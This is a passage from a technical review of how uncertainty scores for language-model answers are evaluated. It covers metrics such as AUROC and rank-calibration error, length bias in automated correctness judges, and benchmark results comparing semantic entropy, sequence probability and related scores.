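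| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| **AURAC** | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

A useless score gets an AURAC equal to the model's ordinary accuracy. On a model that is right 90% of the time, that is 0.90, which is higher than the 0.80 in this example. Even a perfect ordering would reach only about 0.995 on a large set of questions, so there is little room for improvement. AURAC is useful for comparing scores on the same model and questions, but it is misleading across models.

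The prediction–rejection ratio corrects for this by measuring how much of the gap between a random order and a perfect one a score closes. Here it is (0.80 − 0.60)/(0.87 − 0.60), or about 0.75. The CoCoA results use this scale, from 0 to 1. The ratio depends on the limit set on how many answers the software may reject.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, propose rank-calibration error, which tests whether accuracy falls as uncertainty rises. *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) gives a practical formula. The software sorts the answers by uncertainty into $B$ groups of equal size and computes

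$$\text{RCE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|n_b - m_b|}{B-1},$$

where $n_b$ is the number of groups at least as accurate as group $b$, and $m_b$ is the number whose uncertainty is no higher. Both counts include group $b$ itself. Suppose three groups, from least to most uncertain, have accuracies of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6. The counts match for the first group and differ by one for each of the others, so the error is (0 + 1/2 + 1/2)/3, or 0.33. If the last two accuracies were the other way round, it would be 0.

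Rank-calibration error works with graded correctness, so an answer can be partly right. But it depends only on the order of the groups' accuracies. If three groups of answers, from least to most uncertain, have accuracies of 0.62, 0.61 and 0.60, the error is a perfect 0, even though the uncertainty score is almost useless for deciding which answers to trust.

### How correctness judges make mistakes

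Human labels are expensive, so most experiments use software to judge answers. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation, published between 2020 and 2026 in the main archive of computational linguistics. Of the 61 that used an automated judge, only 14 checked it against human judgments. Language models were the most common judges (26 papers), followed by measures of word overlap (19).

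The most common overlap measure is ROUGE-L, which uses the longest word sequence that the answer shares with the reference. Precision is the length of this sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is the length divided by the number of words in the reference. Researchers usually take the harmonic mean of the two, called F1, and count an answer as right if its F1 reaches a threshold such as 0.3 or 0.5.

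Suppose the reference is "Canberra". The answer "Canberra" has an F1 of 1. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/6, which gives an F1 of 0.29. A threshold of 0.3 therefore marks it wrong. The same threshold marks "3 October 1998" correct against the reference "1 October 1998", because its F1 is 0.67.

The choice of threshold can also affect which score looks best. When Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, negative log-likelihood looked worse than the other scores at ROUGE-L thresholds below 0.2 and best at thresholds above 0.8. They found no principled way to choose between these thresholds.

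### When label errors favour one score

Some label errors do little harm. If half of the answers are right and the judge flips each label at random with probability $p$, the measured AUROC is on average

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = (1-2p)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} + p.$$

With 10% of labels flipped, true values of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.74 and 0.66. The gap shrinks but the order stays the same.

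The ranking of the estimators can change if the label errors are related to the uncertainty score. Suppose a model gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and half of each group are short and half long. Length is unrelated to correctness here, so its true AUROC as an uncertainty score is 0.5. If the judge marks all the long right answers as wrong, the 50 answers labelled right are all short, while 100 of the 150 labelled wrong are long, so the measured AUROC of length is 0.83. A score that perfectly separates the truly right answers from the wrong ones, but otherwise ignores length, also gets 0.83, so the test can't distinguish it from length.

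*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that any such shared bias distorts AUROC, and shows that answer length causes this bias in practice. Sequence probability and the F1 version of ROUGE-L both fall as an answer gets longer. The researchers tested eight uncertainty methods with four models of about 7 billion parameters and four question sets, changing only the correctness judge. The seven judges were based on word overlap, embeddings or language models.

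To find out which automatic judges of correctness to trust, one study collected four human labels for each of 450 answers from a Qwen model. A prompted 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check factual consistency, agreed best with the human labels. Most of the overlap and embedding measures agreed poorly. The exception was ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1, which requires the whole reference answer to appear in the model's answer. This measure does not penalize long answers, but a model could exploit that by listing many possible answers.

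The estimators' rankings changed with the judge. Answer length, counted in tokens or characters, looked competitive under the overlap and embedding labels but came last under the language-model judges. Sequence probability, perplexity and trained probes also changed rank a lot.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found similar changes when researchers replaced ROUGE-L labels with those of GPT-4o mini. They tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on three question sets, with ten sampled answers per question. These are some of the average AUROCs:

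| Score | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, GPT-4o mini | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

EigenScore measures the spread of the sampled answers' hidden states. On both Llama and Mistral, it beat semantic entropy when answers were graded with ROUGE-L but lost when they were graded with GPT-4o mini. Answer length may explain much of this reversal, since EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy.

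The paper's abstract reports performance drops of up to 45.9%. The largest was for perplexity with Mistral on questions from Google searches, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That is a drop of 31% from the original value. The 45.9% comes from dividing the drop by the lower value instead.

The researchers also had people label 200 Mistral answers. People judged about 60% of the answers that ROUGE-L marked wrong to be right, compared with 26% of those that GPT-4o mini marked wrong. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE-L and GPT-4o mini disagreed, so these error rates are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary sample.

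A further test repeated the sentences in each answer without changing the facts. Four repetitions raised the measured AUROC on the Google questions from 0.852 to 0.964, so longer answers are enough to improve the result under ROUGE-L.

Length was still a good predictor under the better labels. When prompts included five example answers, the best length measure had an average AUROC of 0.751 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, both only about 0.02 below semantic entropy. This seems to conflict with Santilli and colleagues' finding that length came last under language-model judges. Part of the explanation may be that they measured the length of a single answer, while the best length measures here used all ten samples, taking their average length for Mistral and the spread of their lengths for Llama. The length of a single Llama answer had an AUROC of only 0.671, the lowest of any score in that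 comparison. Choosing the best length measure separately for each model also overstates how well length predicts, because the spread of lengths had an AUROC of only 0.610 for Mistral.

### Choosing a judge

Researchers who have several judges to choose from can pick the one that favours their preferred method. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* measured how much this could help. G-NLL, the negative log-likelihood of the greedy answer, finished in the top three in 38% of tests when results were averaged over several language-model judges, and in 69% with the most favourable judge and settings for each test. The share rose from 13% to 44% for perplexity and from 31% to 56% for answer length.

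The paper recommends computing the AUROC separately with several judges that use different models and prompts, then averaging the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC was as high as 0.04, so a 95% interval could extend about 0.08 in each direction. Averaging over four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further.

Averaging over judges can't remove an error they all share, and giving them the same prompt can cause such an error. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares two instructions for judges. The first counts any claim that the reference doesn't support as an error, while the second counts only contradictions and false claims. If the reference is "Canberra" and the model answers "Canberra, an inland city", the answer fails under the first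 instruction and passes under the second.

A person labelled 900 answers from three models for factual correctness. Valjakka and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with these labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-5.4's kappa was between 0.02 and 0.31 with the first instruction, depending on which model had written the answers, and between 0.62 and 0.78 with the second. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa was above 0.69 with both instructions. The kappa between two people labelling the same answers was 0.81.

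Nearly all of GPT-5.4's errors with the first instruction were right answers marked wrong. Removing extra details from answers that a judge had assessed with this instruction cut the share of right answers it marked wrong from 52.9% to 23.2%. Longer answers usually contain more details, so a language-model judge can bring back much of the length bias it was supposed to remove.

Ilia and Aziz studied how a judge's two kinds of error affect the comparison. A judge can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, and the effect depends on the uncertainty score of that answer:

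| Judge's error | Answer has low uncertainty | Answer has high uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a wrong answer | The score gets undeserved credit | The score gets an unfair penalty |
| Rejects a right answer | The score gets an unfair penalty | The score gets undeserved credit |

If the credits and penalties from mislabelled answers are roughly equal, they cancel out. The balance can differ between two uncertainty scores even with the same judge, because the scores place those answers differently. A judge's overall accuracy does not show this difference. In Ilia and Aziz's experiments, judges with similar F1 scores against human labels often produced different rankings.

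The best uncertainty scores usually lost the most AUROC when judges replaced human labels. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the confidence the model stated in words had an AUROC of 0.92 under human labels. It lost an average of 0.11 under good judges and 0.22 under mediocre ones. For Qwen2.5 7B, predictive entropy came last under human labels, with an AUROC of 0.67, but gained 0.29 under poor judges and usually ranked first or second. Random errors alone would lower the highest AUROCs most, because they pull every AUROC towards 0.5. But they wouldn't move the worst score to the top, so the poor judges' errors must have been related to the scores.

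Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend checking the judge within the experiment that uses it. They suggest labelling a sample of answers by hand, ranking the uncertainty scores using those labels, and seeing whether the automated judge's labels give a similar ranking. In their tests, 100 labelled answers per model and question set were enough to distinguish good judges from bad ones. They warn against relying on another paper's check, since a different model or set of scores can change the result.

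Some tasks can be graded without a judge that compares texts. Unit tests can check a program, and simple rules can check whether a text meets constraints such as a required number of words. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* uses both. However, an uncertainty score that works well on code may not work well on factual questions, and in the paper's experiments the best score varied by task.

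### Five mistakes in testing a score for a practical decision

Even with correct labels, a test can answer the wrong question. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, tested discrete semantic entropy as a way to decide when to pass a question from a small model to a larger one, which they call escalation. They used it on made-up arithmetic problems and on GSM8K, with ten answers from the small model to each question. They describe five mistakes, several of which they had made themselves:

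1. Leaving the target unstated. On GSM8K, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.871 for predicting whether the small model was wrong, but 0.734 for predicting whether the larger model would correct it. If both models fail, the small model's answers may vary widely, but escalation doesn't help. A paper should therefore say which outcome it predicts.

2. Leaving out a difficulty baseline. On the arithmetic problems, semantic entropy detected the small model's errors with AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs. Multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations, both visible in the question, gave 0.839 and 0.830. Sampling ten answers therefore added nothing useful there. On GSM8K, the number of steps in the reference solution had an AUROC of only 0.649, so semantic entropy did add information.

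3. Using a test with no room for improvement. Always using the larger model gave 65.6% accuracy on the arithmetic problems, while a perfect choice between the two models would have given 67.7%. On GSM8K, the figures were 48.4% and 57.2%. Researchers can calculate this difference from the two models' answers before testing any score.

4. Ignoring the cost of sampling. If a larger-model answer costs 12 times as much as a small-model answer, sampling ten small-model answers and escalating 56% of questions costs 10 + 0.56 × 12, or 16.7 units per question. Always using the larger model costs 12. With five samples the cost fell to 11.6, and accuracy was 52.0%, still above the larger model's 48.4%.

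5. Generalising from one dataset. A cheaper method looked up similar past questions to predict whether the larger model would succeed. Its AUROC was 0.908 on arithmetic and 0.518 on GSM8K. Before running the second test, Pishehvar and colleagues had found that similar arithmetic questions almost always had similar difficulty, so they expected the method to do worse where wording doesn't reveal difficulty.

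The GSM8K result for semantic entropy held up on a second sample of questions, but it comes from one dataset and one pair of Gemma models. It is therefore only weak evidence about other tasks, according to the fifth rule.

### What a fair test needs

Tests should include a measure of how well answer length alone predicts errors, using both the answer the user sees and the sampled answers. Researchers disagree about what it means when length predicts errors well. If the judge penalises long answers, the result is an artefact. But if a model gives longer answers when it hasn't learned the correct one, length is real evidence, and correcting for it would discard useful information. One way to separate these explanations is to compare answers of similar length, using human labels for correctness. If an uncertainty score still separates right answers from wrong ones, it provides information that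 length doesn't.

Researchers broadly agree that automated labels should be checked against human judgments, but they agree less on what the people should assess. Santilli and colleagues told annotators to decide whether an answer meant the same as the reference and to ignore their own knowledge, while Valjakka and colleagues let annotators look facts up. High agreement between automated and human labels therefore means different things in the two papers. Some researchers also dispute yes-or-no labels because they don't record partly right answers, which is one reason Huang and colleagues prefer a metric that accepts graded labels.

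Comparisons between sampling methods should use the same number of answers for each. When Pishehvar and colleagues varied only that number on GSM8K, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.791 with three answers, 0.865 with five and 0.862 with ten. Comparing one method with three answers to another with ten could therefore show a gap of 0.07 due only to the number of answers. Even with equal samples, one method may use more compute because it also runs an equivalence judge on dozens of pairs. Reporting one comparison with equal samples and another with equal total compute is reasonable, since the better method may differ between them.

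The outcome a score is tested on predicting should match how people will use the score. A score used to decide whether to show an answer should predict errors in that answer, and a score used to decide whether to search for documents should predict whether searching would help. Most of the papers discussed here test only how well scores predict errors.

Error bars are the most openly disputed requirement. Farquhar and colleagues reported averages without standard errors, arguing that the spread mostly reflects which models and datasets they chose, and that consistent results across datasets are better evidence. But individual results can be noisy. For an AUROC of 0.79 on 400 questions, half of them answered correctly, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.04. Sampling new answers adds more noise. When Pishehvar and colleagues resampled answers to the same 96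 arithmetic problems, the AUROC changed by 0.037. Many reported gains from new methods are smaller than that.

A paired bootstrap gives a more precise comparison of two scores. It repeatedly resamples the questions with replacement and recomputes the difference in AUROC each time. Because both scores are computed on the same questions in each draw, much of the noise cancels. But error bars and consistent wins cannot reveal a biased judge, because a judge that penalises long answers can favour the same scores on every dataset.

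## What the comparisons on question answering show

The best uncertainty score differs across the main comparisons. Semantic entropy performed best in the experiments that introduced it. In later benchmarks, the probability of a single answer often matched or beat it, and the ranking of the scores changed from task to task. Much of this variation comes from differences in answer length, what the questions tested and which baselines the researchers included.

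### The first results for semantic entropy

In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. The models answered about 8,000 TriviaQA questions from memory and about 8,000 CoQA questions with a supporting passage, giving ten answers to each. An answer counted as right if its ROUGE-L overlap with the reference was above 0.3. The table gives the results for the largest model:

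| | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the answers | 50.6% | 82.3% |
| AUROC, semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| AUROC, number of distinct meanings | 0.79 | 0.66 |

With this model, semantic entropy also beat lexical similarity and predictive entropy, with or without length normalisation. Its lead grew with model size. The results were similar when Kuhn and colleagues graded answers by exact match or by another overlap measure, though all such measures can favour answers of a certain length.

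Counting meanings worked nearly as well as semantic entropy on TriviaQA but much less well on CoQA. For the CoQA questions that the model got right, the sampled answers had an average of 1.27 distinct meanings per question. At least 73% of these questions therefore had only one meaning, and a count can't rank them against each other. The 2023 formula for semantic entropy can, because it doesn't rescale the cluster probabilities to sum to one. Rescaling would give every single-cluster question a score of zero, but without it the score is the negative logarithm of the total probability of the sampled strings. Some of semantic entropy's lead on CoQA may therefore come from sequence probability rather than from grouping answers by meaning.

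Farquhar and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2024 with six chat and instruction-tuned models: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion. The questions came from TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ, Google searches and SVAMP, a set of maths word problems. The models received no supporting passages and answered in sentences that averaged 96 characters. Farquhar and colleagues checked their correctness labels against human judgments. These are the average AUROCs over the 30 combinations of model and question set:

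| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), which asks the model about its own answer | 0.698 |
| Predictive entropy, length-normalised | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's average score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. The answers were full sentences, which favoured a method that groups paraphrases. The classifier got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. It may also have been a weak example of its kind, since the accuracy probes of Phillips and colleagues performed much closer to semantic entropy.

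Neither of these main comparisons included the sequence probability of a single answer, which needs no extra samples and turned out to be a strong baseline.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

P(True) comes from Kadavath and colleagues. The model first answers the question. A second prompt repeats the question and answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The score is the probability the model assigns to A.

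In another version, the prompt also lists five answers that the model gave to the same question. In the paper's example, the question is who was the third president of the United States. The list contains Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and the model then judges whether Monroe is the correct answer. This version combines agreement with self-assessment, because the prompt shows how often each answer appeared.

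Kadavath and colleagues tested models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, and larger models were generally better at judging their own answers. Listing the other answers helped on all the short-answer tasks, but less on code and on maths with written solutions. Without worked examples in the prompt, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly stayed near 50%. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved the models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

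Later results for P(True) vary more than those for any other score here. Kuhn and colleagues found that it did far worse than semantic entropy with OPT, even with ten examples in the prompt. It improved with model size in Farquhar and colleagues' tests, and it beat semantic entropy with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model in Nikitin and colleagues' tests. It was mostly no better than chance in two of the benchmarks below, which used models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. P(True) therefore seems worth trying only with a large model. Its main advantage is that it can detect some consistent errors, which measures of agreement among answers can't.

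Kadavath and colleagues also trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict, from the question alone, whether more than half of its sampled answers would be right. A classifier like this can do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of questions. After training on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.864 on new TriviaQA questions, but 0.624 on GSM8K and 0.606 on a story-completion test.

### Sequence probability against sampling

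LM-Polygraph is a software library that implements dozens of uncertainty scores so that researchers can compare them under the same conditions. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues used it to test about 30 scores in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024). They criticised earlier papers, including one by Kuhn and colleagues, for comparing new methods with entropy but not with sequence probability.

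The main experiments used two models without instruction tuning, Mistral 7B and the 12-billion-parameter Stable LM 2. They covered four question sets (CoQA, TriviaQA, MMLU and GSM8K) as well as translation and summarisation tasks. For CoQA and TriviaQA, correctness was a graded score from AlignScore. The evaluation metric was the prediction–rejection ratio.

On MMLU, where the answer is a single letter, sequence probability ranked first for Stable LM and second for Mistral. It also ranked second on CoQA for Mistral, but on GSM8K it was far below the best scores. Scores based on agreement, such as the degree score and SAR, did best on TriviaQA and CoQA overall but fell well behind on MMLU.

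Vashurin and colleagues also sorted all the outputs by length into groups of roughly equal size:

| Output length in characters | Sequence probability | Semantic entropy | SAR | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
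| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

Sequence probability did best on outputs of up to six characters, and the degree score did best on longer ones. This makes sense for one-letter answers, which have no paraphrases to merge. If a model gives option B a probability of 0.83, the software can read that number directly, while ten samples can only give an estimate in steps of 0.1, such as 0.8 or 0.9. In a long output, the sequence probability also reflects dozens of wording choices.

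However, the results in this table can't separate the effect of answer length from the effect of task type. The shortest outputs are probably mostly multiple-choice letters, and the longest are probably maths solutions, translations and summaries.

A further test used only the text returned by GPT-4o mini and the instruction-tuned versions of both models. The degree score, eccentricity and the eigenvalue score had the best averages. On MMLU, though, a model's stated confidence performed better than agreement among its answers, most clearly for GPT-4o mini.

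Vashurin and colleagues also used individual claims in biographies, labelled by GPT-4, to compare six scores that don't use sampling. Claim-conditioned probability did best in English, Arabic and Russian, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.74, and roughly tied with P(True) in Chinese at 0.61. Fadeeva, who helped develop claim-conditioned probability, also worked on the benchmark.

### Thresholds, altered prompts and combined scores

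A threshold chosen on one set of questions may not suit another. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested this for 19 uncertainty scores with Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini. They also used GPT-4o mini to judge whether the answers were correct.

They used 500 questions to choose a threshold that would catch a target share of wrong answers, then measured the share it caught among 1,000 test questions. The average recall error is

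$$\text{ARE} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r^* \in \mathcal{R}} |r^* - r|,$$

where $r^*$ is the target share, $r$ is the share actually caught and $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of targets from 0 to 1. An error of 0.17 means that the threshold missed its target by an average of 17 percentage points. These are the results for Llama on TriviaQA:

| Score | Threshold set on TriviaQA | Set on Natural Questions | Set on GSM8K |
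|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 |
| Length-normalised sequence probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Degree | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.169 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

Most thresholds worked well on questions from the same set, but many failed when the calibration questions were maths problems. Across both models, only semantic entropy, MARS and two versions of eccentricity kept their error below 0.10 in every test on TriviaQA. This is an advantage for semantic entropy that AUROC doesn't measure. But a low error isn't enough to make a score useful. A score drawn at random would have an error close to zero, because its distribution would be the same on every set of questions.

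Adding typing mistakes or earlier chat messages to the prompts had little effect on most scores. Instructing the model to answer confidently and without hesitation reduced the scores' performance, and for GPT-4o mini it affected the probability-based scores most. Scores based on agreement among the answers were less affected. A company that tells its chatbot to sound confident could therefore weaken its own error detection.

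For long answers, turning each claim into questions for the model worked better than scoring the original claims, but the results were still clearly worse than on TriviaQA.

Combining all 19 scores helped in some cases. Bakman and colleagues used 100 labelled questions to put the scores on a common scale, and also tried learning a weight for each. These are the prediction–rejection ratios:

| Method | Llama, TriviaQA | GPT-4o mini, TriviaQA | Llama, GSM8K | GPT-4o mini, GSM8K |
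|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single score | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Average of standardised scores | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Learned weights on calibrated scores | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The plain average gained 0.06 in one case and lost 0.10 in another. Learned weights were safer, with gains of 0 to 0.04. These gains are small for a method that computes 19 scores per answer, although the best single score is hard to identify in advance. Two well-chosen scores may provide much of the benefit. For example, Del and colleagues found that vote share and stated confidence worked much better together than either did alone.

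### Forty-six estimators on four tasks

Agnimo and colleagues tested whether a score that works on one task also works on another. They ran 46 estimators on Mistral 7B Instruct and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models. The four tasks, with about 2,000 test questions each, define an error differently:

- RAGTruth gives the model a source text to summarise, answer questions from or turn into prose. A response counts as wrong if people found at least one passage in it that the source didn't support.
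- PreciseWikiQA asks short factual questions based on Wikipedia pages.
- LongWiki asks for long answers, and marks each one on the number and share of its claims that Wikipedia supports.
- NonExistentRefusal asks about invented things, and the only right response is to reject the premise.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged the last three tasks. The scores that use sampling drew ten answers at temperature 1. These are AUROCs averaged over the three models:

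| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens in the response | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| CoCoA | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Semantic density | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
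| Degree, using entailment | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| P(True) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

The degree score and semantic density did best on short questions but were worse than chance on RAGTruth and NonExistentRefusal. To measure how far the rankings carried over, Agnimo and colleagues used Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

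Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated. For a fixed model, the average tau between tasks was only 0.09 to 0.13. Ignoring ties, this means that a score that beat another on one task had about a 55% chance of beating it on a different task. Rankings carried over better between models on the same task, with a tau of 0.71 for LongWiki, 0.66 for PreciseWikiQA, 0.34 for RAGTruth and 0.30 for NonExistentRefusal.

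On RAGTruth, the number of tokens in the response had the best AUROC of any score for the 13-billion-parameter Llama, at 0.75. The shortest fifth of its responses contained unsupported material 27% of the time, and the longest fifth 85% of the time. This is partly because RAGTruth counts a whole response as wrong if it contains one unsupported passage. If every sentence had a 10% chance of being unsupported, a response of 3 sentences would be wrong 27% of the time and one of 18 sentences 85% of the time. When Agnimo and colleagues compared responses of similar length, the average AUROC of the token count fell to between 0.54 and 0.57.

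Length didn't explain every good result. For Mistral, sequence probability and claim-conditioned probability both reached 0.76 on RAGTruth and stayed between 0.64 and 0.75 among responses of similar length. For the two Llama models, both measures fell to around chance or below among responses of similar length. A score based on the model's attention weights, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones, averaged 0.69 on RAGTruth, the same as the token count.

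RAGTruth was also an awkward test for sampling-based measures. Its human labels apply to responses that the models wrote when other researchers built the dataset. Agnimo and colleagues could recompute the token probabilities of those responses, but any new samples came from a separate run. Semantic entropy therefore measured how much the new samples varied and did not take the labelled response into account.

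There are other reasons not to generalise from these figures. The study used three small, old models because RAGTruth has labelled responses from only six. Those three answered only 7% to 13% of PreciseWikiQA's questions correctly. After exclusions, the 7-billion-parameter Llama had 130 right answers and 1,637 wrong ones, so its AUROCs depend on few right answers. With a system that is usually right, the task is instead to find a few errors among many correct answers.

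The way the study computed semantic entropy may also have lowered its score. The published formula double-counts repeated strings and doesn't length-normalise their probabilities, so short strings get more weight. This could explain why semantic entropy scored 0.68 on PreciseWikiQA while the number of meanings scored 0.73. The study's software follows LM-Polygraph, so the same problem may have affected Vashurin and colleagues' results.

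Some computationally demanding scores ranked the answers much as less demanding ones did. Sequence probability, claim-conditioned probability and CoCoA had rank correlations of at least 0.78 with one another, although sequence probability needs neither extra samples nor a second model. Wrong answers don't necessarily have unusual hidden states, and scores that measure how unusual a response's hidden states are did badly almost everywhere.

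### Very small models

Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. The study used seven pairs of models, each with a small model and a larger one, and five sets of multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. The small model answered each question five times at a temperature of 0.7. If the semantic entropy of those answers was above a threshold, the system passed the question to the larger model.

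In one example, the small model answered D, A, B, D and C. The entropy was 1.33 nats, which was above the threshold, so the question went to the larger model, which correctly answered B. Passing uncertain questions to a larger model gave the best accuracy in 13 of the 35 tests, while using the small model's single answer was best in 11. The average gain was 26 percentage points when the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 passed questions to Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, but only 3 points when it passed them to a larger SmolLM2. For Gemma 3 1B, which tended to repeat the same wrong answer, accuracy fell by an average of 3 points.

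These gains are weak evidence that semantic entropy chose the right questions to pass to the larger model. The study measured accuracy, not AUROC, and the seven approaches it compared didn't include passing questions at random or always using the larger model. On one dataset, the SmolLM2 and Phi system passed 80% of the questions to Phi, so most of the gain there may reflect Phi's greater ability.

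The software also seems to have misread some answers. On WinoGrande, where each question has two options and guessing gives 50%, the smallest Qwen model had a starting accuracy of 5% to 8% and Llama 3.2 1B had 0%. A larger model could gain a lot just by giving its answer in the expected format. Each test also had only 20 to 50 questions, so one question changes the accuracy by 2 to 5 points.

Mudgal reports that token entropy was useless at this scale because it was below 0.01 bits in 32 of the 35 tests, for right and wrong answers alike. Such low entropy is hard to reconcile with the variety among the samples. If every token had a probability above 0.999, five answers of three tokens each would be identical at least 98% of the time. The entropy measurements and the samples probably didn't come from the same distribution, so the result isn't good evidence against using token probabilities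 in general.

### Why the winners differ

Answer length explains part of the disagreement. Sequence probability did best on very short outputs in the LM-Polygraph results, and Aichberger and colleagues' greedy-answer score was also strongest on short answers. Farquhar and colleagues used full-sentence answers, where grouping by meaning can help most.

How a method uses its samples also matters. On PreciseWikiQA, semantic entropy trailed sequence probability by 0.03, while the degree score and semantic density each beat sequence probability by 0.04. So sampling helped on short answers, but only for some sampling-based scores. Both of the better scores use graded similarity, which may explain their lead.

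A score has to detect different things in different tasks. When a model answers from memory, missing knowledge often makes its answers vary. In a summary, a model can add a detail that the source doesn't contain, and may assign it a high probability because it is plausible. Agreement among samples is also a poor guide to whether a summary is faithful, because faithful summaries vary too. Liang and colleagues also point out that papers label correctness in different ways and then compare their results as if the labels meant the same thing.

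A comparison can include only the scores that can be computed from what the model returns. Sequence probability can't be computed when the model returns only text, which partly explains why agreement scores did best in the tests with GPT-4o mini.

These comparisons provide little evidence about the strongest current models. Most used models with no more than 13 billion parameters, and the largest open model had 70 billion. The evidence from newer models comes from narrower tests. Goloburda and colleagues, whose five models included GPT-4.1, found that semantic entropy and sequence probability performed almost equally well on questions with a single right answer. In Knowlton and colleagues' agent system, GPT-5.4's answers varied too little for semantic entropy to flag many errors.

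### Which scores to try

Sequence probability belongs in every comparison where the provider returns token probabilities, since it costs almost nothing. The other choices depend on the task and on access:

| Situation | Scores to try first | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, with token probabilities | Sequence probability | Post-training can make it overconfident |
| Short factual answers, with token probabilities | Sequence probability, then CoCoA or semantic density | The gain may not justify ten samples |
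| Full-sentence answers | Degree score or semantic entropy | Both depend on the equivalence judge |
| Open-ended questions, text only | Degree score or eccentricity | Neither detects consistent errors |
| Multiple choice, text only | Stated confidence, combined with vote share | Thresholds for stated confidence transfer badly |
| Answers based on a supplied document | Sequence probability or claim-conditioned probability | Compare both with the number of tokens |
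| One threshold for several kinds of question | Semantic entropy or eccentricity | A stable threshold can still rank answers badly |

If users need to see a percentage, Vashurin and colleagues recommend isotonic regression, which uses labelled answers to convert scores into expected quality while keeping their order.

These suggestions are only a starting point. About 100 labelled questions from the intended use would be better evidence than any published average. Without such labels, a study of the same task with a different model is a safer guide than a study of the same model on a different task, because Agnimo and colleagues found that rankings carried over much better between models than between tasks.
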